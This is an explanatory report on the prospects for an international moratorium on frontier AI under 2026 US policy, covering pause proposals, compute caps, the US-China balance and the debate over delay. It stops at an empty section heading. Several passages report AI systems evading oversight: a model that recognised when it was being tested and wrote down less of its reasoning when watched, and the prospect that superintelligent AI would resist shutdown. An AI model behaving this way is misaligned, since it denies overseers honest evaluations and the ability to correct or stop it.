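# Whether an international moratorium on frontier AI development is achievable under US policy in 2026

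## What a moratorium on frontier AI would stop, and who would have to agree

A moratorium on frontier AI is a proposed agreement between governments to halt the development of the most capable AI systems, for a set time or until stated conditions are met. Scientists, campaigners and some politicians have asked for one since 2023, but none exists. Most of the leading companies it would bind are American, and the US government has opposed international limits on AI. For that reason, some UK parliamentarians who want a halt think it is unachievable for now.

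How far out of reach a moratorium is depends on what it would stop. Campaigners, legislators and AI companies have used words such as "pause", "ban" and "slowdown" for proposals that forbid very different things, and a government that would never sign one might sign another.

### Terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a rule that names a particular model soon becomes outdated. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 and campaigners then used as their benchmark, is now far behind the frontier. A small number of companies build these models, and universities have almost stopped. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, counts 87 notable models from industry in 2025 and one from academia.

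Developers train a model by having computers process very large quantities of text and other data and adjust the model's internal numbers until its output improves. Compute is the computing power used to train or run a model. It is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single calculation on numbers with a decimal point. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (2026) counts models trained with more than 10²³ FLOP (a one followed by 23 zeros) and puts the cost of training at that level at hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. A thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips, running at 40 per cent of their peak speed, would perform 10²³ FLOP in about three days, but frontier models take far more compute than that.

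Superintelligence means AI that would far exceed human ability in nearly all intellectual tasks. Nobody has built it, and definitions differ. Lord Tarassenko, a crossbench peer, preferred Google DeepMind's five-level scale, which runs from the ability of an unskilled human to superintelligence (*Superintelligent AI Debate*, Parallel Parliament, 2026).

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building better AI systems with little or no human involvement. Each generation would help design the next, and progress might become too fast for people to supervise. Companies have already automated part of this work. A 2026 report by IFP, a Washington think tank, divides the work into software engineering (writing the code for experiments and training runs) and research taste (deciding which experiments are worth trying), and finds clearer evidence of rapid progress in engineering than in taste.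 It is unclear whether partial automation has sped up AI progress overall. Anthropic's own measurements suggest a steeper trend since its Mythos models, but independent benchmarking showed no speed-up as of August 2026.

### Five proposals under similar names

The simplest proposal is a fixed-term pause on training. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the US non-profit Future of Life Institute and its co-signatories, called for a halt of at least six months to the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. Within days, the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that other AI research and the use of systems already on the market would stay legal. The institute also conceded there that the new regulators, audits and tracking systems it wanted would take longer than six months to set up. A fixed-term pause therefore leaves open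 what happens when it expires.

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute launched in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence with no fixed end date. The prohibition would last until most scientists agree that developers will do it safely and keep the result under control, and the public strongly supports it. The statement names no body that would decide when either condition is met. Much AI development would stay legal. The institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), describes controllable AI tools for particular problems in health, energy and education as the alternative that the signatories favour. A company could also keep training larger models, provided that none turned out to be superintelligent, but nobody can be sure of this beforehand.

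Legislators who have tried to turn the idea into law have had to widen it. In the United States, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Senator Sanders and Representative Casar, defines the forbidden system as one that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Matching people across a broad range of tasks is a much lower standard than outperforming all of them at nearly everything, and a court might find that some models now on sale meet it. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator is running. In Britain, the *UK ASI Security Bill*, from the campaign group ControlAI, would have the government monitor and restrict the "precursors" of superintelligence, and ban them where appropriate, while seeking an international agreement to do the same.

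A cap on training compute avoids the question of what counts as superintelligent. Governments would set a maximum number of FLOP for any training run, while smaller runs and the use of existing models would stay legal. The cap could be permanent or temporary, and inspectors could in principle apply it before a model exists, because a large run needs many chips and a lot of electricity. OpenAI suggested a related limit before the 2023 letter, when it wrote that the most advanced developers might at some point agree to limit how fast their training compute grows. The Future of Life Institute suggested a compute threshold as one way to carry out its pause, saying that most researchers thought total compute was a good proxy for a model's power. Researchers who drafted treaty texts in 2025 and 2026 used compute caps.

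Compute is an imperfect proxy for capability. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B achieves results comparable to those of xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), thanks to better selection of its training data. This example compares parameters rather than compute, and a few benchmarks don't establish general ability, but it suggests that any fixed cap would permit more capable models each year unless governments kept lowering it.

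Pacing means slowing or scheduling frontier development by agreement without stopping it. The term spread in July 2026 with *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies at an early count and over 1,300 at a later one. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that pacing would need. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* stressed that the text does not call for a stop or a pause. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement.

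It is unclear what pacing would forbid. IFP calls the word vague and proposes its own definition. Governments would specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. Once a company crossed a threshold, incentives would push it to move chips and staff from that research to wider use of existing AI or to work on safety and society's defences. All other development would continue. IFP acknowledges that AI could still improve much faster under this scheme than it does today, so a "paced" industry might move faster than the one the 2023 signatories wanted to halt.

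Common safety standards would not halt development by themselves. Governments would agree how developers must test and secure their models and what they must report, but developers who complied would not have to slow down. IFP also recommends a version of this, in which the United States would use its existing AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in capabilities, and countries with national AI institutes would do the same among themselves. The UK's institute, the AI Security Institute (AISI), tests frontier models. The government founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The UK hopes that the G20 will adopt an AI safety agreement, the Manchester Compact, in November 2027.

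A safety standard works as a halt for as long as no developer can meet it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the superintelligence statement, told the Future of Life Institute that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures. A government that refuses to discuss a ban may still accept a standard with the same effect, though it would have to believe that its own companies could meet it.

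### The parties whose consent matters

Most frontier AI development would continue under a moratorium that excluded the United States. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72 per cent of the AI compute installed since 2022 is in the US and about 10 per cent is in China. Stanford HAI counts 50 notable models from the US in 2025, 30 from China and five from South Korea. It also counts 5,427 data centres in the US, more than ten times as many as in any other country. The five developers with the most compute are probably OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google and Meta, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), and all five are American.

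China has far less compute, but it is the only other country with a large group of frontier developers, and American opponents of a halt would immediately ask what Chinese companies were doing during it. China relies partly on foreign chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the country's main AI chip designer, to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Any agreement with China would have to cover these smuggled chips, which neither government has properly counted.

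The US and China may be enough to start with. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI and signed the pacing statement, argued that pacing need not begin as a global scheme, since a joint commitment by the two countries would sway many others. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces the remark and endorses the statement. But a prohibition meant to last for decades would need more countries to sign, because the banned work could move to a third country.

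Together, the chipmaking states could deny new chips to a country that stayed outside an agreement. TSMC of Taiwan makes almost every leading AI chip, as Stanford HAI notes, although its American plants have begun to operate. Closelooknet's market overview, *Who Owns the AI Chip Buildout?* (2026), lists ASML of the Netherlands as the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, two South Korean companies with about 88 per cent of the specialised memory that AI chips need, and Japan with over 90 per cent of certain essential materials. The overview's market shares are best read as rough. These states could not switch off chips already delivered, so their consent would matter more the longer a halt lasted.

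Companies do not sign treaties, and governments can bind them by law without their consent. That consent still matters because companies hold the technical knowledge that a workable rule needs and have the influence to obstruct one. They face a version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by defecting whatever the others do, but all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. A company that slows down alone loses customers, staff and investors to its rivals and does little to reduce the overall danger, whereas none loses ground if all slow down together. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported a growing consensus among American developers that a slowdown might soon be necessary and that no single lab could risk going first. An outside rule would remove the disadvantage of slowing down, which helps explain why executives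 might welcome a government-imposed slowdown that they would not begin themselves. The consensus has gaps, however. Mowshowitz noticed that xAI, now part of SpaceX, was conspicuously missing from the pacing statement.

Data centre owners and AI developers are overlapping but separate groups. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent theirs. The five leading developers together probably used less than half of the global total. Much of the rest serves recommendation systems, smaller models and other customers, but a rule that bound only today's frontier developers would still leave much hardware available to a newcomer. A compute cap would therefore also have to cover the cloud companies.

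The UK is not a necessary party. It produced one notable model in 2025 by Stanford HAI's count, and its best-known AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, is American-owned. It is a middle power in AI, a state with diplomatic weight but no leading frontier industry under its own control. Such states can propose texts, host talks and test models, but their signatures alone would stop very little frontier development.

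### Three tests of "achievable"

A moratorium is achievable if it can pass three tests. First, at least the US and Chinese governments must be willing to negotiate. Second, they must be able to agree on a text, with a definition of the forbidden activity that both can accept and a rule for when the halt ends. Third, the parties must be able to sustain compliance over time and verify it, meaning that each can satisfy itself that the others are keeping the agreement. Verification guards against breakout, in which one party returns to prohibited development, secretly or openly, while others still comply.

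A proposal need not pass the tests in that order. Engineers can work on verification while governments refuse to talk, and better verification might make governments more willing to talk. *Pacing the Frontier* says the world lacks the technical and governance tools to pace the frontier deliberately, and it calls for this kind of preparation. The five proposals also have difficulty with different tests. A prohibition on superintelligence is hard to define, a compute cap is easier to define but requires access to data centres, and common standards require the least of a reluctant government.

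A natural limit for "short term" is the end of the US presidential term on 20 January 2029, a little over two years from early December 2026. According to IFP, leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated that AI research could be fully automated by 2028. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has published a simple forecast in which more than 99 per cent of AI research tasks are automated by 2032. If the companies are right, the present administration will decide whether anyone halts or slows this automation, but if METR's date is right, the next administration might still have time to act.

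## 2023 to 2025: the first calls for a pause and the US turn against international AI rules

Campaigners for a halt to frontier AI development began in 2023 by asking companies to stop for six months, and by 2025 they were asking for a prohibition with no fixed end date. Over the same period, the US government went from endorsing international statements on AI safety to refusing them. US policy came closest to the campaign in November 2023, when American and Chinese officials endorsed the same declaration at Bletchley Park in England.

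### The letter of March 2023

The Future of Life Institute dated its letter 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. It called on every AI laboratory to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months, in a pause that would be "public and verifiable, and include all key actors". Governments should impose a moratorium only if the companies could not arrange this quickly. During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols strict enough to make any system that followed them safe "beyond a reasonable doubt", and outside auditors would check compliance.

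The Future of Life Institute's staff wrote the letter after consulting Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who helped develop the methods behind modern AI. Both signed it, as did Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Nine days after the letter's date, the institute counted more than 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors among the signatories. It also admitted that someone had added false names after the draft leaked. The letter now has 31,810 signatories.

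No leading laboratory announced a pause in response. At a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) event in April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the letter was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause" (SiliconANGLE, 2023). An earlier draft of the letter had wrongly claimed that OpenAI was already training GPT-5. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2023), he said the company was not training it and would not "for some time", but was building other things on top of GPT-4 that also raised safety issues.

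Altman's answer showed that OpenAI could keep extending and selling GPT-4 without breaching the letter's terms, at least until it began training a successor. OpenAI had also made no commitment to follow those terms. Musk announced a new AI company, xAI, in July 2023, less than four months after signing the letter.

### Why no pause followed

Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said he never thought an immediate pause would happen (Albergotti, 2023, *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*). For *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), two MIT students emailed 143 early signatories, received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people. Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and some thought it was the wrong request. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" but signed anyway. The signatories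 wanted to give cautious developers a justification for slowing down, push regulators to act and get the public's attention.

This paper was written for a university course and was not peer-reviewed, and its sample was small and self-selected. But its participants had signed the call for a pause, so they were probably more hopeful about it than the field as a whole.

The plan also needed all the leading developers to stop together, and it gave none of them a reason to believe the others would. Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, told Struckman and Kupiec that a pause was unlikely, partly because the developers lacked that trust. The Future of Life Institute believed that the developers would like a pause and that a public commitment by all of them would relieve the competitive pressure. But the letter named nobody to organise that commitment or to carry out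 inspections.

Outsiders also could not have measured compliance. The institute suggested a threshold based on training compute, but OpenAI had declined to publish how much compute it used for GPT-4, so a rival that wanted to stay below the limit would have had to guess what it was.

The letter had called on governments to step in if the companies did not pause, but governments were not ready either. No US regulator had clear power to stop a training run, and Congress had passed no law on frontier AI. Anthony Aguirre, executive director of the Future of Life Institute, said in the institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) that the "steering wheel and brakes don't even exist right now". Six months later, in *The Pause Letter* (2024), he acknowledged that the companies had not paused and had, if anything, sped up. He blamed their commitment to speed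 and competitive advantage, and concluded that lawmakers would have to impose safety from outside.

The organisers claim the letter changed what people felt able to say. Tegmark told Albergotti that many researchers had been anxious about the pace of AI but feared being called Luddites, and that his main aim was to make the conversation legitimate. He pointed to the Senate hearings that followed and to politicians' new willingness to ask questions. Six months after the letter, the Future of Life Institute also pointed to emergency meetings at the White House, a stronger draft of the EU's AI law and polls in which Americans preferred a slowdown. Aguirre later cited President Biden's executive order on AI, the Bletchley summit and the European Parliament's approval of the EU AI Act.

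The claim about public debate is plausible, but the letter's part in the new laws is harder to establish. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, two years before the letter, and ChatGPT and GPT-4 would have alarmed some politicians without help from campaigners. The letter had at least one direct link to government, since Ian Hogarth, an investor who had signed it, became chair of the British taskforce that grew into the AI Safety Institute. His appointment suggests that the government did not hold his signature against him, but it doesn't prove that the letter changed British policy. Gary Marcus, a psychologist who also signed, was less satisfied than the organisers. In September 2023 he complained to the Future of Life Institute of "a lot of talk" and too little action, with no new laws passed.

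### From the extinction statement to Bletchley

The heads of the laboratories did sign the next prominent warning, which required much less of them. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale ...". Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic among the signatories, along with Bengio, his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and professors from Chinese universities. Meta's leaders did not sign.

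The sentence did not call for a pause, a law or a treaty. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, it was meant to help people voice concerns about the most severe risks and to show how many experts shared them. Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) observed that 22 words hardly supplied the nuance Altman had found missing from the pause letter. A simpler explanation for his signature is that the statement required nothing of OpenAI. Still, ministers could now quote the heads of three leading developers putting the danger from their own technology on a par with nuclear war.

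The US government acted first. On 30 October 2023, Biden signed an executive order on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI. Among other things, it required companies to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, a thousand times the 10²³ threshold for a large-scale model, and to share the results of their safety tests. Companies did not need permission for these training runs, so the order did not restrict them, but a government enforcing a compute cap would need the same kind of information.

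Two days later, on 1 November, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023) at a summit convened by the UK. They recognised the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and resolved to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on the risks. They set no limit on training and asked countries to consider a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation, so a government could sign the declaration without giving up any plan to build more powerful systems.

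China took part in the summit but did not join the smaller group that backed a plan on the second day. Under the plan, governments would test new models before release, and the testing was voluntary. The UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the EU and ten countries, including the United States but not China, as well as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The US also used the summit to announce its own AI safety institute, as Privacy Laws & Business' *UK, US, China and EU commit to cooperate on AI* (2023) reported.

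Some participants wanted to go further. According to the UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), they discussed a rule under which governments would presume a model dangerous until its developer had proved it safe, and the model would have to pass through "gates" before deployment. They also discussed government testing early in a training run, and several wanted to turn voluntary commitments into law. The gates would have been a conditional halt on release, but developers could have kept training models. The participants left these ideas to the next summits, in South Korea and France.

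At the summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below that level. Each company would choose its own level, and no government agreed to enforce the promise. By the time leaders met in Paris in February 2025, the United States had a new president.

### The US government changes course

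Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, removing the legal basis for compulsory reports on the largest training runs. Three days later he signed *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, an order that made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and gave officials 180 days to write an action plan. A government whose aim is dominance has an obvious reason to refuse a halt, because it would stop the competition or might let a competitor catch up.

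The Paris summit of 10 and 11 February was the first international test of the new policy. The organisers had renamed the event the AI Action Summit and widened its agenda well beyond safety. The final statement, as published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), linked AI to the UN's development goals and to narrowing the digital divide between countries. Down To Earth's *AI Action Summit* (2025) reported that India, China, the European Commission and more than 50 countries had signed it and that the summit had sidelined discussion of AI's risks. The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign.

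The US and Britain gave different reasons for not signing the Paris statement. Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety, and warned that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry as it was taking off. The British government said that the statement gave too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal sufficiently with national security. The US refusal is the better guide to the prospects of a moratorium. The statement was non-binding and asked no company to stop anything, so an administration that would not sign it was very unlikely to sign a treaty requiring companies to stop frontier AI development.

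*Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, published on 23 July 2025, starts from the premise that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. Its three parts cover faster innovation, more data centres and power stations, and American leadership abroad. The international part criticises efforts at the UN, the OECD, the G7, the G20 and elsewhere for promoting "burdensome regulations" and vague codes of conduct, and proposes to counter Chinese influence in these bodies. It also calls for tighter export controls on AI chips and for the sale of American AI systems to allies.

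The plan still recommended research into how to understand and control AI systems. It assigned the testing of frontier models for national security risks to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which was called the US AI Safety Institute until the Commerce Department renamed it in June. The government therefore kept some of the expertise an international agreement would need, but rejected the forums where other governments might negotiate one.

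The United States made its rejection explicit at the United Nations. In August 2025 the General Assembly had set up a scientific panel on AI and an annual dialogue on AI governance, neither with binding powers. On 24 September Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, told the Security Council that the United States totally rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". A day earlier, Trump had proposed to the General Assembly an AI verification system to help enforce the ban on biological weapons. The administration thus objected to international authority over AI, but not to verification or arms control in general. Kratsios's wording might not rule out a deal negotiated directly between governments, with no central body, although nothing in US policy that year pointed towards one.

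### October to December 2025: a broader call and a domestic order

On 22 October 2025, four weeks after Kratsios spoke, the Future of Life Institute launched its Statement on Superintelligence (Bloomberg Government, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). The pause proposed in 2023 would have expired by itself. The new prohibition would stay until there was scientific consensus on safety and public support, which put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted to proceed.

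The campaigners had also looked for new allies, especially on the American right. Hardin's list of signatories includes Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck and two evangelical leaders, as well as Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, and Mike Mullen, a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Bengio, Hinton and Russell signed again. None of the three laboratory heads who had signed the sentence about extinction is on the list. The number of signatures later far exceeded the 2023 total, reaching 71,390 on one of the institute's websites and 134,015 on another. The two counts may differ only because the sites were last updated at different times.

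The Future of Life Institute was inconsistent about what the prohibition would cover. It described superintelligence in the statement's preamble as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while the wording in Hardin's announcement was "most" cognitive tasks. The difference hardly matters in a petition, but in a treaty it could determine whether a particular model was legal.

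To support its second condition, the institute published a national poll of Americans on the same day. In the poll, 64 per cent favoured holding off on superintelligence until scientists agreed that it was safe and controllable, 73 per cent favoured robust regulation, and 5 per cent were content with unregulated development. Tegmark told Hardin that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", which overstates the last result, because people who did not endorse the status quo may have been undecided or may have wanted modest rules and no prohibition. The 64 per cent figure is the better guide to support for the proposal, although the campaign commissioned the poll itself.

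The statement did not change White House policy, and the administration's next major step targeted regulation inside the United States. With no federal law on frontier AI, some states had begun to write their own. In September 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom signed a California law requiring the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. In July, the Senate had already voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a ten-year freeze on enforcing state AI laws.

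Trump instead signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, on 11 December 2025. He directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered onerous. States with listed laws could lose some federal broadband money. He also asked officials to draft a federal law that would override conflicting state rules, with exceptions for matters such as child safety. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so California's would stay in force unless a court blocked it or Congress overrode it.

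## The arguments for and against a global pause

The October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence shaped the current dispute over a pause by putting the burden of proof on developers. The Future of Life Institute introduced it with a list of possible harms, from economic obsolescence and lost liberties to human extinction.

Some prominent opponents of a pause agree that the danger is real. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who had called for a slower pace in September, wrote that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits and that developers can build it safely. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, quoted these reasons a day later in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) and disagreed. He wants to pause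 AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to it.

### The case for a pause

The case rests on four premises:

- No known method ensures that AI systems more capable than people do what their developers intend.
- If such a system escaped control, the harm could be irreversible.
- Competition stops any one developer from slowing down alone.
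- Extra time would let safety research and public institutions catch up.

If all four are true, governments should halt the development of such systems together and use the time to make them safe.

Lord Browne, a former British defence secretary, wrote in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* (2026) that if someone built superintelligence tomorrow, "we would have no means of controlling it". Developers now rely heavily on testing, but capable models make tests harder to interpret, because good behaviour in a test is weak evidence if the model knows it is being tested. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026), safety testers found that OpenAI's Astra model could tell about half the time that it was being tested. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it.

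Amodei answers that the size of the risks depends on how people build AI, and that "with the right choices, we can make them very small" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). He also distrusts predictions of disaster drawn from theory. The main such theory, instrumental convergence, holds that almost any goal gives a capable system reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off. In an earlier essay, Amodei wrote that people who do not build AI systems every day underestimate how often such neat stories turn out wrong. The mathematician Olle Haggstrom replied in *Full speed ahead!* that Amodei should then explain concretely why this story would turn out wrong in humanity's favour. Amodei's point is a good one against anybody who is certain of doom, but it does little to weaken the premise, which is only that nobody has a method known to work.

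The fear of irreversible harm comes from what a superintelligent system might do after a mistake. Browne pointed out that superintelligent AI could improve itself, copy itself and resist being shut down, none of which a nuclear weapon can do. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, replied that going without superintelligence is not safe either. He compared humanity to a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether to have a risky operation. The patient may die during surgery but will certainly die without it, and death from old age is irreversible too. The comparison works for each person alive today, but less well for humanity as a whole, because new generations replace people who die and humanity has no known equivalent of a terminal illness.

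80,000 Hours reported that OpenAI's 2025 safety framework allows the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections. Despite this competitive pressure, a company could try a conditional pause. Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, described a developer that stops capability research on its own terms, moves staff to safety work and products, and resumes if nobody follows. He was answering the blogger Scott Alexander, who supports a global pause but opposes a campaign focused on persuading companies to stop unilaterally. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) also attacked Alexander's position in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. Irving conceded that the company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals were following, and that companies rarely act on such evidence. Bostrom adds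 that such a pause expires when a competitor catches up, which at present would take a few months. A conditional pause might therefore start a collective one, but it couldn't replace it.

### How much safety a delay would buy

A pause would help only if safety researchers used the time to develop protections. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, modelled a company that divides its compute between serving customers, research into stronger models and safety research. In his main scenario, full-speed development takes 18 months and carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Without protections, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as a risk limit of roughly 1 per cent a month allows, so safety research would have to halve the danger nearly six times. If the company devoted all its compute to safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, or about 17 months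 in total.

Gan then allowed the company a year's delay, giving it 30 months in total. The company could meet both the safety limit and the deadline only if safety research were at least 57 per cent as productive as he assumed, and even that might not be enough, since it must also develop the model. He also examined a policy of doing safety research before development. When safety research was just productive enough for this policy to work, the chance of catastrophe fell to 8 per cent and customers lost 13 per cent of the value of five years of AI services.

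Nobody has measured how productive safety research is, and Gan based his figures on the AI Futures Project's judgements, not on data. His model is still useful because it shows what a pause has to include. If companies gave the idle chips to their customers, safety knowledge would not grow, and the models already in use would still pose a risk. A moratorium that stops training but pays for no safety research may therefore reduce risk very little.

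People who want more time disagree widely about how much. Amodei wrote in September that "an extra year or two" spent on alignment, the work of making AI pursue the goals its developers intend, could greatly reduce the risk (The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*). Lifland thinks getting the risk very low would take many years. His colleague Thomas Larsen suggested "maybe a decade or so" in Axios' *First look* (2026), which reported the group's call for a verified slowdown by the US and China. Larsen's group also wants governments to have time to deal with job losses and the concentration of power, problems that might persist after engineers solve alignment.

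In reply, Bostrom proposes that developers move quickly to build a system as generally capable as people, then pause before full deployment. He expects safety research to be moderately productive until that point, very productive for some weeks or months while developers study the actual system, and then fast for perhaps another year before it slows. His plan requires developers to recognise when they have reached that point and to contain the system while they study it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with a commentary, rejects the plan because researchers have no reliable way to predict when a model will become dangerous. The draft would instead set conservative limits early.

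### Lives lost while waiting

The strongest moral objection to a pause is that it could lead to more deaths by delaying superintelligence. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might prevent many of those deaths. A pause would also delay scientific discoveries and economic growth.

Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligent medicine would keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which means *x* must be below about 97 per cent. This threshold depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence raised the remaining 40 years only to 60,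 the threshold would be about 33 per cent.

Few people propose never launching it, so his next model asks how long to wait. People die at a yearly rate *m₀* before the launch and *m₁* after a successful one, while the chance of catastrophe starts at *p₀* and safety work shrinks it at a rate *r*. The best waiting time is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p₀*(*m₀* + *r*) / (*m₀* − *m₁*)]

or zero if the expression in square brackets is 1 or less. Take a starting risk of 20 per cent. If safety work removes 1 per cent of the remaining risk each year, the formula says to launch at once, because waiting achieves so little. At 10 per cent a year it gives a wait of eight months, and at 50 per cent about two and a half years. At 90 per cent the wait falls to 15 months because the work is soon done.

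Bostrom sets *m₀* at 2.5 per cent, which corresponds to an average of 40 remaining years of life at a constant risk of death. But 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.8 per cent of the world's population a year, so the model overstates deaths during a short wait about threefold. Using 0.8 per cent in the formula lengthens the eight months to roughly eleven years. The right answer is probably between eight months and eleven years, because the death rate among people alive today will rise as they age.

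One reply is that a pause would preserve much of AI's benefit. 80,000 Hours points out that people could keep using today's models and finding new uses for them in science and medicine. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising the AI Futures Project's "Plan A" for an international slowdown, say that AI frozen at its present level would still transform the world over 20 years about as much as the internet did. The signatories of the 2025 statement also favour specialised tools for curing diseases. A pause could still lead to deaths by delaying cures that need a more capable system than any that exists, but fewer than the full 170,000 a day.

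Haggstrom objects on moral grounds that Bostrom counts only people alive today, and mostly the length and quality of their lives, whereas many people also care about those not yet born. He also doubts that ordinary people would accept anything like a 20 per cent risk of being killed in exchange for a chance of living to 1,000, and complains that Bostrom never asks for their consent. In the LessWrong discussion *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, Bostrom answered that he was examining one moral view among several, without claiming it was correct. His 97 per cent figure is therefore a result about life expectancy under certain assumptions, and a government could not treat it as an acceptable level of risk.

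### Rivals who keep going

Opponents in Washington most often argue that China would gain if the United States stopped and China did not, so an American government should refuse to stop. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) quotes the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, as writing that a one-sided moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The companies most concerned with safety would be the most likely to obey, so a badly enforced halt could leave development to less careful companies.

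Both points are sound objections to one country halting alone, but the 2025 campaigners want a prohibition that covers everyone. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* uses game theory to argue that states could support a global halt out of self-interest under some conditions, although it accepts that the scope for one currently looks limited.

An opponent can still doubt that a treaty would hold. Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* (2026) cites the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as evidence. The treaty recognised five nuclear-armed states, and four more countries have since acquired the bomb. The article credits American protection of allies, more than the treaty, with stopping others. Four new nuclear states in over half a century is a slow spread, and many supporters of arms control would call it a success. But if a single superintelligent system could endanger everyone, a ban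 on building one would have to work better than the nuclear treaty has.

Rodriguez and Cox report a more hopeful view from Plan A, which predicts that a secret project running on smuggled chips could not keep up with the open ones. But Plan A lets open projects continue slowly under inspection. Under a complete halt, they would make no progress, and a secret project with enough time could overtake them.

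### A jump in progress after the halt

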